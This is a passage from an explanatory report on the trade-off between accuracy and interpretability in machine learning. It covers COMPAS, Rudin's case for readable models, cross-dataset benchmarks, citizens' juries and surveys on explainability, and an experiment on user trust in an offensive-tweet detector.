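In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant complained that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample to validate their results. It also said they were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because most of these record a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. If so, the secret formula may be fairly short. Rudin also concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if equivant published it.

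COMPAS is therefore a black box because it is secret, and it may not be complex. The simple models compared with it are good evidence that its secrecy gave the courts no extra accuracy, but they don't show whether a complex model could do better. Rudin cites other studies that address this question, in which standard machine learning and interpretable models were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending for many types of crime. But if untrained people do as well as the software, all of these methods may be too inaccurate for decisions about someone's liberty.

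A short model also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three. Equivant's correction weakens this point, since a mistake in an answer that isn't used in the score doesn't affect the prediction.

Because the COMPAS formula was secret, outsiders also had to guess how it worked. The news organization ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that imitates COMPAS may include race even if COMPAS does not. That would be the opposite of the error in the earlier bank example, where the explanation left out the postcode that the model used. Publishing the formula would have shown whether race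 was an input, though not whether the scores were fair.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would let organizations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would put the burden of proof on those who want to use the black box.

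The proposal depends on Rudin's claim that the many models with nearly the best accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, usually include a readable one. The set is often large because limited data cannot separate models of similar accuracy. If one model is right about 700 defendants in a sample of 1,000 and another about 695, the difference could easily be luck. The models in a large set may make different predictions about individual defendants, and this variety makes it more likely that one of them is simple.

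This argument is about likelihood, as Rudin says. It is strongest for noisy outcomes such as crime, where even the best model makes many mistakes. If the outcome follows an intricate pattern with little noise, few models will come close to the best one's accuracy, and all of them may be complicated.

Someone also has to find the readable model. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises this sum:

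(share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

λ is the increase in error rate that the designer will accept for one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules that is wrong in 34% of cases scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, and a list of ten rules that is wrong in 30% scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the program picks the short list, which has the lower score. With λ at 0.005, the scores are 0.355 and 0.350, and the program picks the longer list. Rudin's own method thus weighs accuracy against readability. She claims that on well-prepared tables of data, a readable model usually loses almost no accuracy.

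She also argues that reading a model can raise accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and discarding false assumptions about where the data came from. The discovery about missing heart rates in the pneumonia records is similar. Studies that run every algorithm once on the same file cannot measure this advantage.

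### The case for complexity

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman stated the opposite view, that simple, readable predictors are generally less accurate than complex ones. The random forest, which he invented, shows why this can happen. It combines hundreds of decision trees, each grown from a different sample of the data. Errors peculiar to one tree tend to cancel out, but a person can no longer follow a single path from the facts to the prediction.

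*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) credits Breiman with distinguishing two aims of machine learning: predicting new cases and learning how the inputs relate to the outcome. Someone who cares only about prediction has little reason to accept a less accurate model. The pneumonia researchers needed both, because they had to know whether a pattern would still hold once hospitals began acting on it.

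DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability when it launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Its announcement included a chart showing that the more accurate a method was, the less explainable it was. Rudin points out that the chart's axes had no units and that it wasn't based on data. She also asks whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by a 1984 decision-tree algorithm when comparing them with a 2018 deep neural network.

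*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, contains a similar chart but calls it "tentative". It acknowledges that complex models are not always more accurate, and limits the trade-off to problems where good performance requires complexity. This narrower claim is easier to defend and fits images and language well.

A single pixel in a photograph has no meaning by itself, unlike a column such as previous arrests in a table of court records. If the camera moves slightly, almost every pixel changes while a bird in the picture stays the same, so no short list of rules about particular pixels can recognise the bird. Similarly, the meaning of a word in a text depends on the words around it. Deep neural networks handle such data by building their own intermediate features, which people usually cannot name. The INSEAD Knowledge article *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*,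 from the business school INSEAD, generally favours simple models but says a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for face recognition, medical images and generative AI.

Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks researchers can make the networks partly interpretable. Her example is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network actually uses these comparisons to reach its answer, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. However, the network learns what counts as a resemblance during training, so the user can see which parts matched but not why.

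### Comparisons across many datasets

Single cases such as pneumonia and COMPAS may be unrepresentative. Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and two colleagues therefore compared models on 90 public datasets, all tables with a yes-or-no outcome. Their interpretable models were decision trees, logistic regressions and rule lists with no more than seven parts, a limit they based on how much people can hold in mind at once. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, along with trees, regressions and rule lists too large to read. The researchers trained the models on three quarters of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and compared the best interpretable model with the best black box.

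The best black box beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. Its lead was usually small but very large on a few datasets, and the interpretable model won by a wide margin on a few others. Black boxes had a bigger advantage on datasets where no straight boundary could separate the two outcomes, and a smaller one where much of the data was irrelevant.

INSEAD Knowledge gives almost the reverse account of the same study, reporting that on almost 70% of the datasets a company could use a more explainable model "without sacrificing accuracy". The article may be treating small losses of accuracy as no loss, but it does not explain the discrepancy or mention that black boxes were usually more accurate.

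The limit of seven parts also affects the result. Caruana's pneumonia model, with its 56 terms, would far exceed it. Some of the gap that Goethals and her colleagues measured comes from requiring a model that a person can understand at a glance, and a hospital with time to study a longer model might lose less accuracy. The design also favoured black boxes slightly, because the researchers chose each winner by its score on the test data and had more kinds of black box to choose from.

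They also trained small models to predict the black box's outputs instead of the recorded outcomes. On datasets where black boxes had the advantage, these imitations were more accurate on average than small models trained on the outcomes, possibly because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. On the other datasets there was no significant difference. An organization can use such an imitation to make the decisions, and its explanation of them is then exact. If the black box still makes the decisions, the imitation is only a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong.

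Later work on additive models is more favourable to readable models. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review from 2025, found that neural networks once had an advantage on large tables with many columns, but that the gap had narrowed. In recent years, dataset size no longer explained whether neural networks or additive models did better. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a study by Kruschel and colleagues that compared seven additive models with five black boxes on 20 datasets and found the additive models' accuracy competitive.

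*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a relative of Caruana's model, ranked first at predicting numbers. It also had a slight lead at choosing between two categories, but most of the others were hard to rank on that task, and a dataset's characteristics did not show which method would do best. An analyst with a yes-or-no question like those in hospitals and courts may therefore have to try several methods.

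Black boxes have improved as well. *TabAbax* (2026) reports results from TabArena, an ongoing competition with 51 datasets and 99 methods. In one of its rankings, a new model, Kumo-Tabular, wins about 95% of comparisons with other methods. The win rate does not show how large the wins are, and a tiny improvement might not matter to a hospital. But Goethals and her colleagues tested neither this generation of models nor the additive models that have done well since, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gap in 2026.

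### Whether people understand interpretable models

All these comparisons assume that small trees and formulas are easier to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two surveys of 168 people each. People who worked in education saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail. People who worked in property saw models meant to help tax assessors choose which houses to inspect, by predicting which ones in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

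The best black box's advantage in accuracy depended on the measure. It was right about 89% of the time on both tasks, and the best interpretable model about 88%. But schools could tutor only a quarter of the students, and assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the researchers also checked what share of the top-ranked quarter were correct choices. For students, the two kinds of model tied at 77%. For houses, the best black box reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%, so the black box would make 70 more correct choices in every 1,000 inspections.

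Each participant then used one black box and one interpretable model. They were asked to predict the model's output for a particular student or house, and to name the feature that most affected its output overall. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of model on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. They had particular trouble with the tree diagram, because they often assumed that the feature at the top was the most important. In the housing survey, people who saw the tree mostly chose one of three features, while 71 of the 84 who saw a linear formula all chose the same feature.

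This study is a good reason not to assume that a small model is clear, but it is weaker evidence that black boxes are equally explainable. Every participant received a list of features shaded by importance, so those given a black box already had a short explanation of it, while those given a tree or formula had more to absorb. The second task also confused some participants, as the researchers acknowledge. The surveys did not use the study's most accurate model. Their black box was a random forest, which did no better than the decision tree on the top-ranked quarter of houses.

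Above all, the tasks did not require anyone to find a fault. The pneumonia researchers needed to notice that a model treated asthma as protective, and predicting its output for one patient would not have revealed that. A short list of important features could also have hidden the problem, because it shows that a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. Bell's results apply mostly to people who use a model's advice in their daily work, while the case for readability in hospitals depends more on the specialists who check a model before anyone uses it.

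### When the trade-off exists and who pays for a readable model

For tables of meaningful measurements, such as ages, blood tests and previous arrests, an interpretable model usually loses little accuracy and sometimes none. The loss can be large where the outcome depends on complicated combinations of columns, or where an organization can act on only the highest-ranked cases. For images, sound and language, interpretability does reduce accuracy, though by less in networks whose reasoning is partly explained. For a new table of data, nobody can be sure how large the loss will be until someone has seriously tried to build an interpretable model.

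That attempt takes computing time. Billa and colleagues found that a program that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method. Its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. Leading black boxes can also be slow. In *TabArena* (2025), one of the highest-rated models was a tuned combination of neural networks that needed almost two hours of training for every 1,000 rows of data, while a simpler black box lower in the ranking needed seven seconds.

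Skilled labour is probably the larger expense. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points, before software helped him do it. Many organizations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions this work still costs less than using a flawed model.

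A company can charge for a secret score, but it could not charge much for three rules that anyone can copy. If the score is wrong, the defendant may spend longer in prison while the company loses nothing. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public, which would move the cost to governments or charities.

Rudin's weaker proposal, a duty to report how well interpretable models perform, would leave the cost with the seller. A court could then see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing the interpretable model. The seller would have a motive to build a poor one for the comparison, and Rudin relies on the risk of public criticism to prevent that.

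## Citizens' juries and surveys: what the public chooses when it cannot have both

Researchers in several countries have asked members of the public to choose between a readable model and a more accurate black box. The answers depend heavily on what the system is for, and also on how the researchers pose the question.

### Two juries in Manchester and Coventry

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who spend several days hearing evidence on a policy question, discuss it and vote. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days on whether AI decisions should come with an explanation even if that makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, paid part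 of the cost.

The organizers picked the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match national opinion on automation. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved.

Both juries heard the same witnesses. A statistician and a data protection lawyer gave neutral introductions. Andre Freitas, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, argued for accuracy, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, argued for explainability. The jurors then considered four uses of AI:

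- diagnosing a stroke, including its type, location and severity, from symptoms, medical history and brain scans
- sorting patients who need a kidney by their risk of rejecting it, with priority for those at low risk
- choosing which job applicants to interview by predicting who would perform well
- choosing which people charged with low-level offences to send to a rehabilitation programme instead of court

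For each use, the jurors voted on the same three systems. One followed rules written by human experts and could explain every decision. Another was a random forest, about as accurate as a human expert, which could show which facts mattered but not how. The third was a deep neural network that gave no explanation. The organizers set the accuracy figures to make the choice clear and did not measure them on real systems.

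| | Expert rules | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Errors per 1,000 decisions | 250 | 150 | 50 |
| Explanation | Full | Partial | None |
| Votes for stroke | 0 | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Votes for kidney transplants | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Votes for recruitment | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Votes for criminal justice | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

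No juror was willing to accept 200 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 stroke patients by choosing the expert rules over the neural network. In criminal justice, 15 jurors accepted 200 extra errors per 1,000 decisions to get a full explanation, and another 13 accepted 100 extra errors to get a partial one. The neural network was the choice of 31 jurors for stroke but only 8 for criminal justice, so at least 23 changed their choice between the two, which means most jurors had no fixed preference for accuracy or for explanations.

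The recruitment result is less certain. The Manchester jurors split evenly, six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the random forest. Both groups had the same evidence and facilitators, so a third jury might have changed the overall result. The votes on the other three uses were similar in both cities.

### The jurors' reasons

In the medical cases, jurors mostly talked about survival, wasted kidneys and doctors' time. They felt stroke patients had little need for an explanation of the diagnosis, because doctors don't normally give one, although some who chose the random forest thought an explanation could help patients avoid another stroke. One Coventry group compared a transplant offer to a lottery win, where you "just need to know that you won", but still expected a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions. Several jurors also considered the most accurate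 system the fairest, because hospitals don't have stroke specialists available at every hour.

The lottery comparison fits the patient who gets the kidney. A patient whom the system rates as high-risk and passes over is more like the refused loan applicant and has more reason to ask why. Some jurors seem to have felt this. Thirteen of them said it was very or fairly important to explain transplant decisions, yet at least ten of those 13 must have voted for the system that could not explain them. They wanted an explanation, but not if it meant 100 or 200 more errors per 1,000 decisions.

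For recruitment, jurors doubted there was one best person for a job, so they valued the extra accuracy less. They also thought rejected applicants could use feedback to improve. In criminal justice, they hoped an explanation would show offenders what to work on, let victims see how the decision was made, and start a conversation between the offender and the authorities. Some doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend.

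Bias came up in every case except stroke. One Coventry juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". This is a reasonable argument. If police records of who reoffends partly reflect whom officers choose to arrest, a system that is 95% accurate on those records has partly learned to predict the officers' choices. An explanation might reveal this problem, which the accuracy figure would hide. Other jurors instead hoped that the neural network would remove the prejudices of individual police officers.

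The witnesses may have influenced the votes too. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker at the Stroke Association. For the other two, they heard from a recruiter and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. No rejected applicant or defendant spoke. One juror voted for the neural network in the stroke case because, according to the evidence, stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in witnesses may have affected the comparison. A rejected applicant might have persuaded even more jurors to vote for explanations in the recruitment case, though this is a guess.

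The researchers concluded that the law should not entitle everyone to an explanation of every AI decision, and that policy should vary by field. The votes support this where requiring an explanation does lead to 100 or 200 more errors per 1,000 decisions. They don't show that patients would give up an explanation if accuracy stayed the same, and van der Veer and colleagues point out that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones in medicine. The findings informed guidance on explaining AI decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Under this guidance, organizations should consider the context in which they use AI and its effects on the people concerned.

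### Rating explanations and giving them up

People answer differently when asked whether they value explanations than when asked what they would give up for them. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked both questions in seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*.

In the first studies, participants rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable, assuming that it performed accurately. Nationally representative samples gave average ratings of about 3.7 on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important" and 5 "extremely important". Explanations mattered most for uses such as reviewing parole and least for organizing photographs. Ratings rose when the stakes were higher and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

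Another 261 Americans rated explainability separately for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. They considered it slightly less important for the more accurate systems, but the average stayed above 3.7 at every level. This suggests that people don't want explanations only to protect themselves from a bad system. However, someone can rate both accuracy and explainability as extremely important without saying which they would sacrifice.

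The last two studies made participants choose by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The researchers scored the middle as 0 and preferences for accuracy as negative. The reported statistics imply that the scale ran at least 1.4 points to either side of 0. The average answer was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans.

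The average answer therefore showed only a mild preference for accuracy, falling no more than about a quarter of the way from the middle of the scale to the accurate end. Answers varied widely, and if they were spread evenly around the average, roughly four in ten participants favoured explainability.

The slider's design partly produces this result. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself, so almost nobody has a reason to choose that end. The jurors could choose a system that explained itself fully and was still right 75% of the time. The slider has no such option, because each gain in explanation lowers accuracy by an equal amount. Taken literally, the middle of the slider is a system that is right half the time, and the average participant chose one that was right less than two thirds of the time. Participants probably did not read it so literally,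 so their answers can't be converted into a number of errors. Nussberger and colleagues add that their instructions defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

High stakes and scarcity had raised the ratings for explainability, but they pushed people towards accuracy when they had to choose between the two. Higher stakes moved the average 0.42 points further towards accuracy in the smaller study and 0.28 points in the larger one. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects in the larger study extremely small, but they still find the direction worrying because systems that nobody understands can do the most damage where the stakes are highest.

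### Danish patients and the doctor's responsibility

A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries even on medicine. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, ran a conjoint survey of 1,027 adults chosen to represent the population. Each person made 12 choices among three hospital AI systems, with the option of rejecting all three. The systems differed in six ways, and the researchers estimated how much each one influenced the choices:

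- whether a doctor or the system was responsible for the decision: 46.8%
- how well the system could explain its decision: 27.3%
- whether anyone had tested it for discrimination: 14.8%
- how well it performed: 6.6%
- whether it made diagnoses or planned treatment: 3.0%
- how severe the disease was: 1.5%

On these figures, explanations mattered about four times as much as performance. But the weight of a feature in a conjoint survey depends on the range of options the researchers include. The Danish survey included only systems that were as good as a doctor, somewhat better or significantly better. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they assumed that hospitals would not adopt them.

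In the survey, an explanation as good as a doctor's scored 1.106 and no explanation scored −0.836, a gap of 1.94. Performance significantly better than a doctor's scored 0.267 and performance equal to a doctor's scored −0.319, a gap of 0.59. If the survey had included a system much worse than a doctor, it would presumably have scored far lower, and the weight of performance would have risen without any change in what the respondents cared about, as Ploug and colleagues acknowledge.

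The scores can still be used to compare systems that are good enough to use. When they are added up, a system that performs and explains as well as a doctor gets 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787, while one that performs significantly better but explains nothing gets −0.569. Most of these respondents would evidently give up a better diagnosis to get an explanation, at least when "significantly better" is not quantified, whereas the jurors could see that a better system meant 100 fewer errors per 1,000 patients.

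The range of performance cannot account for the whole disagreement, because the juries' random forest was also as accurate as a human expert, yet very few jurors chose it for medical use. But the random forest could only list the facts that mattered, and most doctors can explain much more than that. The juries never had the option the Danes liked best, a system that matches the doctor on both accuracy and explanation.

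The Danes' strongest demand was that a doctor remain responsible. This may explain why the jurors were relaxed about an unexplained kidney decision, since they pictured a doctor passing it on. A doctor who answers for the decision can provide some of the reassurance that would otherwise come from an explanation.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports a closer result from a dermatology survey, in which patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Patients who had used AI before favoured explainability more strongly, by 29.5% to 16.0%. About 42% of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision.

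### Choosing a system for an organization

Patients and job applicants rarely choose the AI that assesses them. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025, *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*) therefore asked 468 people, most of them in the UK, to imagine choosing a system for an organization to use. The options had the same levels of accuracy and explanation as in the juries. Each participant chose once, for an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or a rehabilitation programme for offenders.

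Overall, about a third of participants chose each of the three systems. The odds of preferring accuracy were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. Based on the researchers' statistical model, about 43% of participants in medicine chose the most accurate system, which gave no explanations, compared with about 29% in hiring and credit and 31% in criminal justice. The fields ranked in a similar order in the jury votes, but even in medicine fewer than half of the survey participants chose the most accurate system.

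Several differences could explain the gap between 43% and the juries' 86% and 92%. The survey took seven minutes, whereas the jurors had days of evidence. Its medical example was the risk of developing an eye disease, which is less urgent than a stroke. Its participants were also choosing on behalf of an organization and may have been thinking about what they would have to justify. The results don't show which of these differences mattered.

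Half the participants saw performance described as an accuracy rate (for example, "95% accurate") and half as an error rate ("5% errors"). This made no significant difference to which system they chose, but those who read about accuracy trusted their choice more, by an average of 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Choices also varied with personality. People who generally trust AI tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoy exploring technology tended to choose transparency. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that both groups may be looking for control in different ways.

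People who use such tools for a living also disagree. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, gave 40 cost experts at a German carmaker 16 versions of a task from their own work, estimating how a design change would affect the cost of a car. Tests on the company's data had confirmed that the least explainable of three models was the most accurate. The experts preferred it in only a few situations, and mostly wanted a simple formula or a method that finds similar past products. Explanations mattered more to them early in a project and when a car was far over its target cost, when colleagues are likely to question the estimate. By contrast, in a study cited by Ploug and colleagues, industry experts choosing software for aircraft turbine maintenance gave performance 61% of the weight and explainability 20%.

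### What buyers will pay

None of these choices included price, which was central to the Center for Data Innovation's objection to NIST. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price* (2022), Pascal König and two colleagues included it in a conjoint survey about a personal AI assistant, with more than 1,000 respondents in Germany. Respondents valued explainable AI, but minor costs cancelled out its appeal. They hardly cared about energy efficiency.

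This is much better evidence for the Center's view than its survey about smart toasters, because its questions are directly about explanations and people do buy assistants for themselves. But both concern conveniences, and people might pay more to learn why a bank refused them a mortgage.

In an earlier version of the study, König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) concluded that consumer demand would do little to bring about explainable AI, so regulation was needed. The Center could take the same finding as a reason to leave explainability to the market. To justify regulation, one would also have to show that explanations benefit people other than the buyer, or that buyers underestimate their value. Explanations of a bank's credit model clearly benefit applicants, who don't buy it, but a similar benefit is harder to show for a personal assistant.

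### Why high stakes lead to opposite choices

Nussberger's participants favoured accuracy more as the stakes rose, yet the jurors wanted explanations in criminal justice, where a mistake can do serious harm. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the jurors compared different uses of AI, while Nussberger and colleagues varied the stakes within a single use, such as allocating vaccines for a mild or a deadly flu. If the flu is deadlier, a wrong decision does more harm, but an explanation is no more useful to the person who gets no vaccine.

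The juries compared uses of AI that differ in more than their stakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of research on public attitudes, lists several considerations that affect whether people favour accuracy over explanations, including how serious the consequences are, how mechanical or subjective the decision is, whether there will be another chance, and whether the information would help the person do something about the decision. A stroke diagnosis is serious, fairly objective and urgent, and the patient can do little with the reasons until after treatment. A rejected job applicant faces a more subjective judgment and can use the reasons to improve an application elsewhere.

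The choice of examples also matters. The slider studies covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, but not criminal justice. Nussberger and colleagues did ask about parole in the ratings, where explainability received the highest possible median score for that use. Their participants might have made an exception for parole on the slider too.

Five days of discussion may have made the jurors more alert to bias in police and company records. But the discussion is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between fields, because Hunsicker's participants had no such discussion and still wanted more transparency in criminal justice than in medicine.

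People may also picture different outcomes in different fields. The jurors who compared a transplant to a lottery were imagining a patient who received one, while those who talked about feedback for job applicants were imagining someone who had been turned down. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), another conjoint survey, found that counterfactual explanations were unpopular except after bad news, such as a refused loan.

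### From stated choices to adoption

All of these participants accepted the accuracy figures as facts. This makes the surveys useful for policy, because they show what people would want if the figures were true. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a system may get its information from the seller, or from tests on patients unlike its own, and a patient may have no figure at all. Explanations appeal to people partly because they offer some way to judge a system whose accuracy is in doubt, and a survey that guarantees the accuracy removes that reason for wanting one.

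A single percentage also doesn't show who the errors harm. The neural network's 50 mistakes in 1,000 stroke cases could be strokes it missed or healthy people it sent for treatment, and jurors might not have regarded these as equally bad. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes errors more informatively, by asking respondents to compare hiring systems that wrongly reject about 10% or about 30% of qualified applicants. From these rates, a qualified applicant can see how much the extra accuracy would help her.

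What people say they value can also be a poor guide to what they choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined this with PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Participants' stated priorities fitted their overall ratings of the responses' qualities, but on average had almost no relation to the text features the researchers had picked to represent those qualities. Information about a participant's preferences did little to improve predictions of which response they would prefer.

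Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes because few people had yet been able to choose between real systems that differed in explainability, but they cite one experiment on behaviour, in which an AI recommended jokes. Participants who found the system opaque avoided relying on it, even though they knew its recommendations were more accurate than other people's.

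## The offensive-tweet experiment: what raises and lowers users' trust

Participants in the surveys had to accept the researchers' accuracy figures for each system. In an experiment, participants can use a system, see some of its mistakes and then say how much they trust it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports such an experiment with software that detects offensive tweets. This was the only experiment that the Center for Data Innovation cited in its filing to NIST.

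### Nine versions of a tweet detector

Participants imagined running the social media accounts of a company with customers aged 15 to 20. They first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive without help. The researchers then gave them 15 "very similar" tweets to label, which were in fact the same ones. This time, each tweet came with a label from an automatic system. Changes between the two rounds showed how much the system had influenced them. Finally, participants answered a questionnaire about how much they trusted the system and how well they thought they understood it.

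Of the 327 people who took part, 286 finished and passed an attention check. Each used one of nine versions of the system, with 30 to 38 users per version.

The versions combined three levels of accuracy with three displays. The best system was a neural network that was right 97% of the time. The middle one was a logistic regression that the researchers made cruder by giving every word the same weight for or against, and it was right 76% of the time. The worst was the neural network trained on reversed labels, which was right 3% of the time.

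Some participants saw only the system's label. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which usually had 14 or 15 words. The highlighted words were either faithful explanations, meaning words that had counted towards the system's label, or words picked at random. To check the difference, the researchers gave each system only the highlighted words. Each system chose the same label as for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time with faithful words, compared with 72% to 77% of the time with random words. The figure for random words is that high partly because four words out of 15 often include an important one.

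### Reported trust in each version

The table shows the results for all nine versions, taken from *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), a master's thesis on the same experiment. Trust and understanding scores are participants' average answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows how often participants replaced their own correct label with the system's wrong one, as a share of the wrong labels they saw.

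| Accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Felt understanding | Wrong labels followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.00 | 4.15 | 4% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.68 | 3.94 | 29% |
| 97% | Random | 2.68 | 3.73 | 12% |
| 76% | None | 2.63 | 3.70 | 8% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.63 | 3.82 | 9% |
| 76% | Random | 2.21 | 2.94 | 8% |
| 3% | None | 2.02 | 2.94 | 7% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.92 | 2.47 | 5% |
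| 3% | Random | 1.95 | 2.50 | 5% |

Among people who saw no explanation, reported trust rose steadily with accuracy, from 2.02 to 3.00. Explanations did not raise trust at any level of accuracy. They lowered trust in the 97%-accurate system by about 0.3 points, whether the words in them were faithful or random. In the 76% system, faithful words made no difference and random words lowered trust by about 0.4 points. People distrusted the 3% system whatever they saw.

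With faithful words, the 97% system scored only 0.05 points higher on trust than the 76% system, which is not a significant difference. The gap closed because the explanation lowered trust in the 97% system, while average trust in the 76% system was the same with and without faithful words. These averages don't fit Papenmeier's suggestion that a good explanation may have persuaded people to trust the weaker system.

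Participants found the 3% system much less predictable than the best system. But the two were equally predictable, because anyone who reversed all of the 3% system's answers would be right 97% of the time. Participants probably judged both systems by how often the labels agreed with their own.

### Why the highlighted words lowered trust

Papenmeier and colleagues think that people expect a system to reason as they do and lose trust when it seems not to. When the 97% system showed only a label, users rarely had reason to doubt it. About 44% of its users saw no mistakes. When it also showed highlights, users could disagree with them, because a neural network picks out words by statistical association. For example, if it has learned that a harmless word often appears in offensive tweets, it may highlight that word as well as the insult.

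The 76% system made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, so its users already had reason to be wary. When it was wrong, faithful words gave them at least some idea why, while random words made no sense as a reason. Users' trust in the 3% system was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The account also leaves open whether people were right to lose trust, as they would have been if the explanations had exposed a fault. But random words lowered trust in the 97% system as much as faithful ones did, so people probably did not lose trust because of anything they had learned about how the system worked.

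Users of the 97% system also felt they understood it best when it gave no explanation. Presumably they agreed with its labels and assumed it had reached them the same way they had. Users' feeling that they understand a system is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has taught them anything.

### Why behaviour told a different story

Users of the 97% system reported the most trust when they saw no explanation, but they followed its wrong labels most often when they saw faithful words. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention while labelling tweets than while answering questions about trust. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to grant a small request if it came with a reason, even an empty one. When the request was larger, people paid attention and the quality of the reason mattered.

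The evidence for this gap is very weak because the 97% system made so few mistakes. Only 14 people saw it give a wrong label with faithful words, and four of them followed it. Two of 17 did so with random words, and one of 23 with no explanation. If explanations made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between four in 14 and one in 23 would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Papenmeier also urges caution about these figures. The 76% system gives better evidence because every user saw it make mistakes. Users followed 8% or 9% of its wrong labels whether they saw faithful words, random words or no explanation.

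The two measures also differ in scope, since the questionnaire covers the system as a whole, while the labels show whether it changed someone's mind about a tweet they had just read. A person can think highly of the system and still be sure that a particular tweet is offensive. The label measure also counts only wrong labels, so a higher figure means more overreliance, which is an undesirable effect for an explanation to have.

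### How far the critics can rely on it

The Center described the main results correctly, but the experiment's evidence that accuracy builds trust comes entirely from a questionnaire. The Center also told NIST that behaviour is a more objective measure of trust than what people say, and the behavioural results don't support its view. Without explanations, participants followed 4% of the wrong labels from the best system, 8% from the middle one and 7% from the worst.

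Explanations could also add little in this task. Anyone can read a tweet in a few seconds and decide whether it is offensive, so highlighting four words showed participants nothing they couldn't see for themselves. Because they had already labelled the same tweets, they could easily judge the system's accuracy. A refused loan applicant can't check the bank's prediction this way. Participants also lost nothing if the software was wrong.

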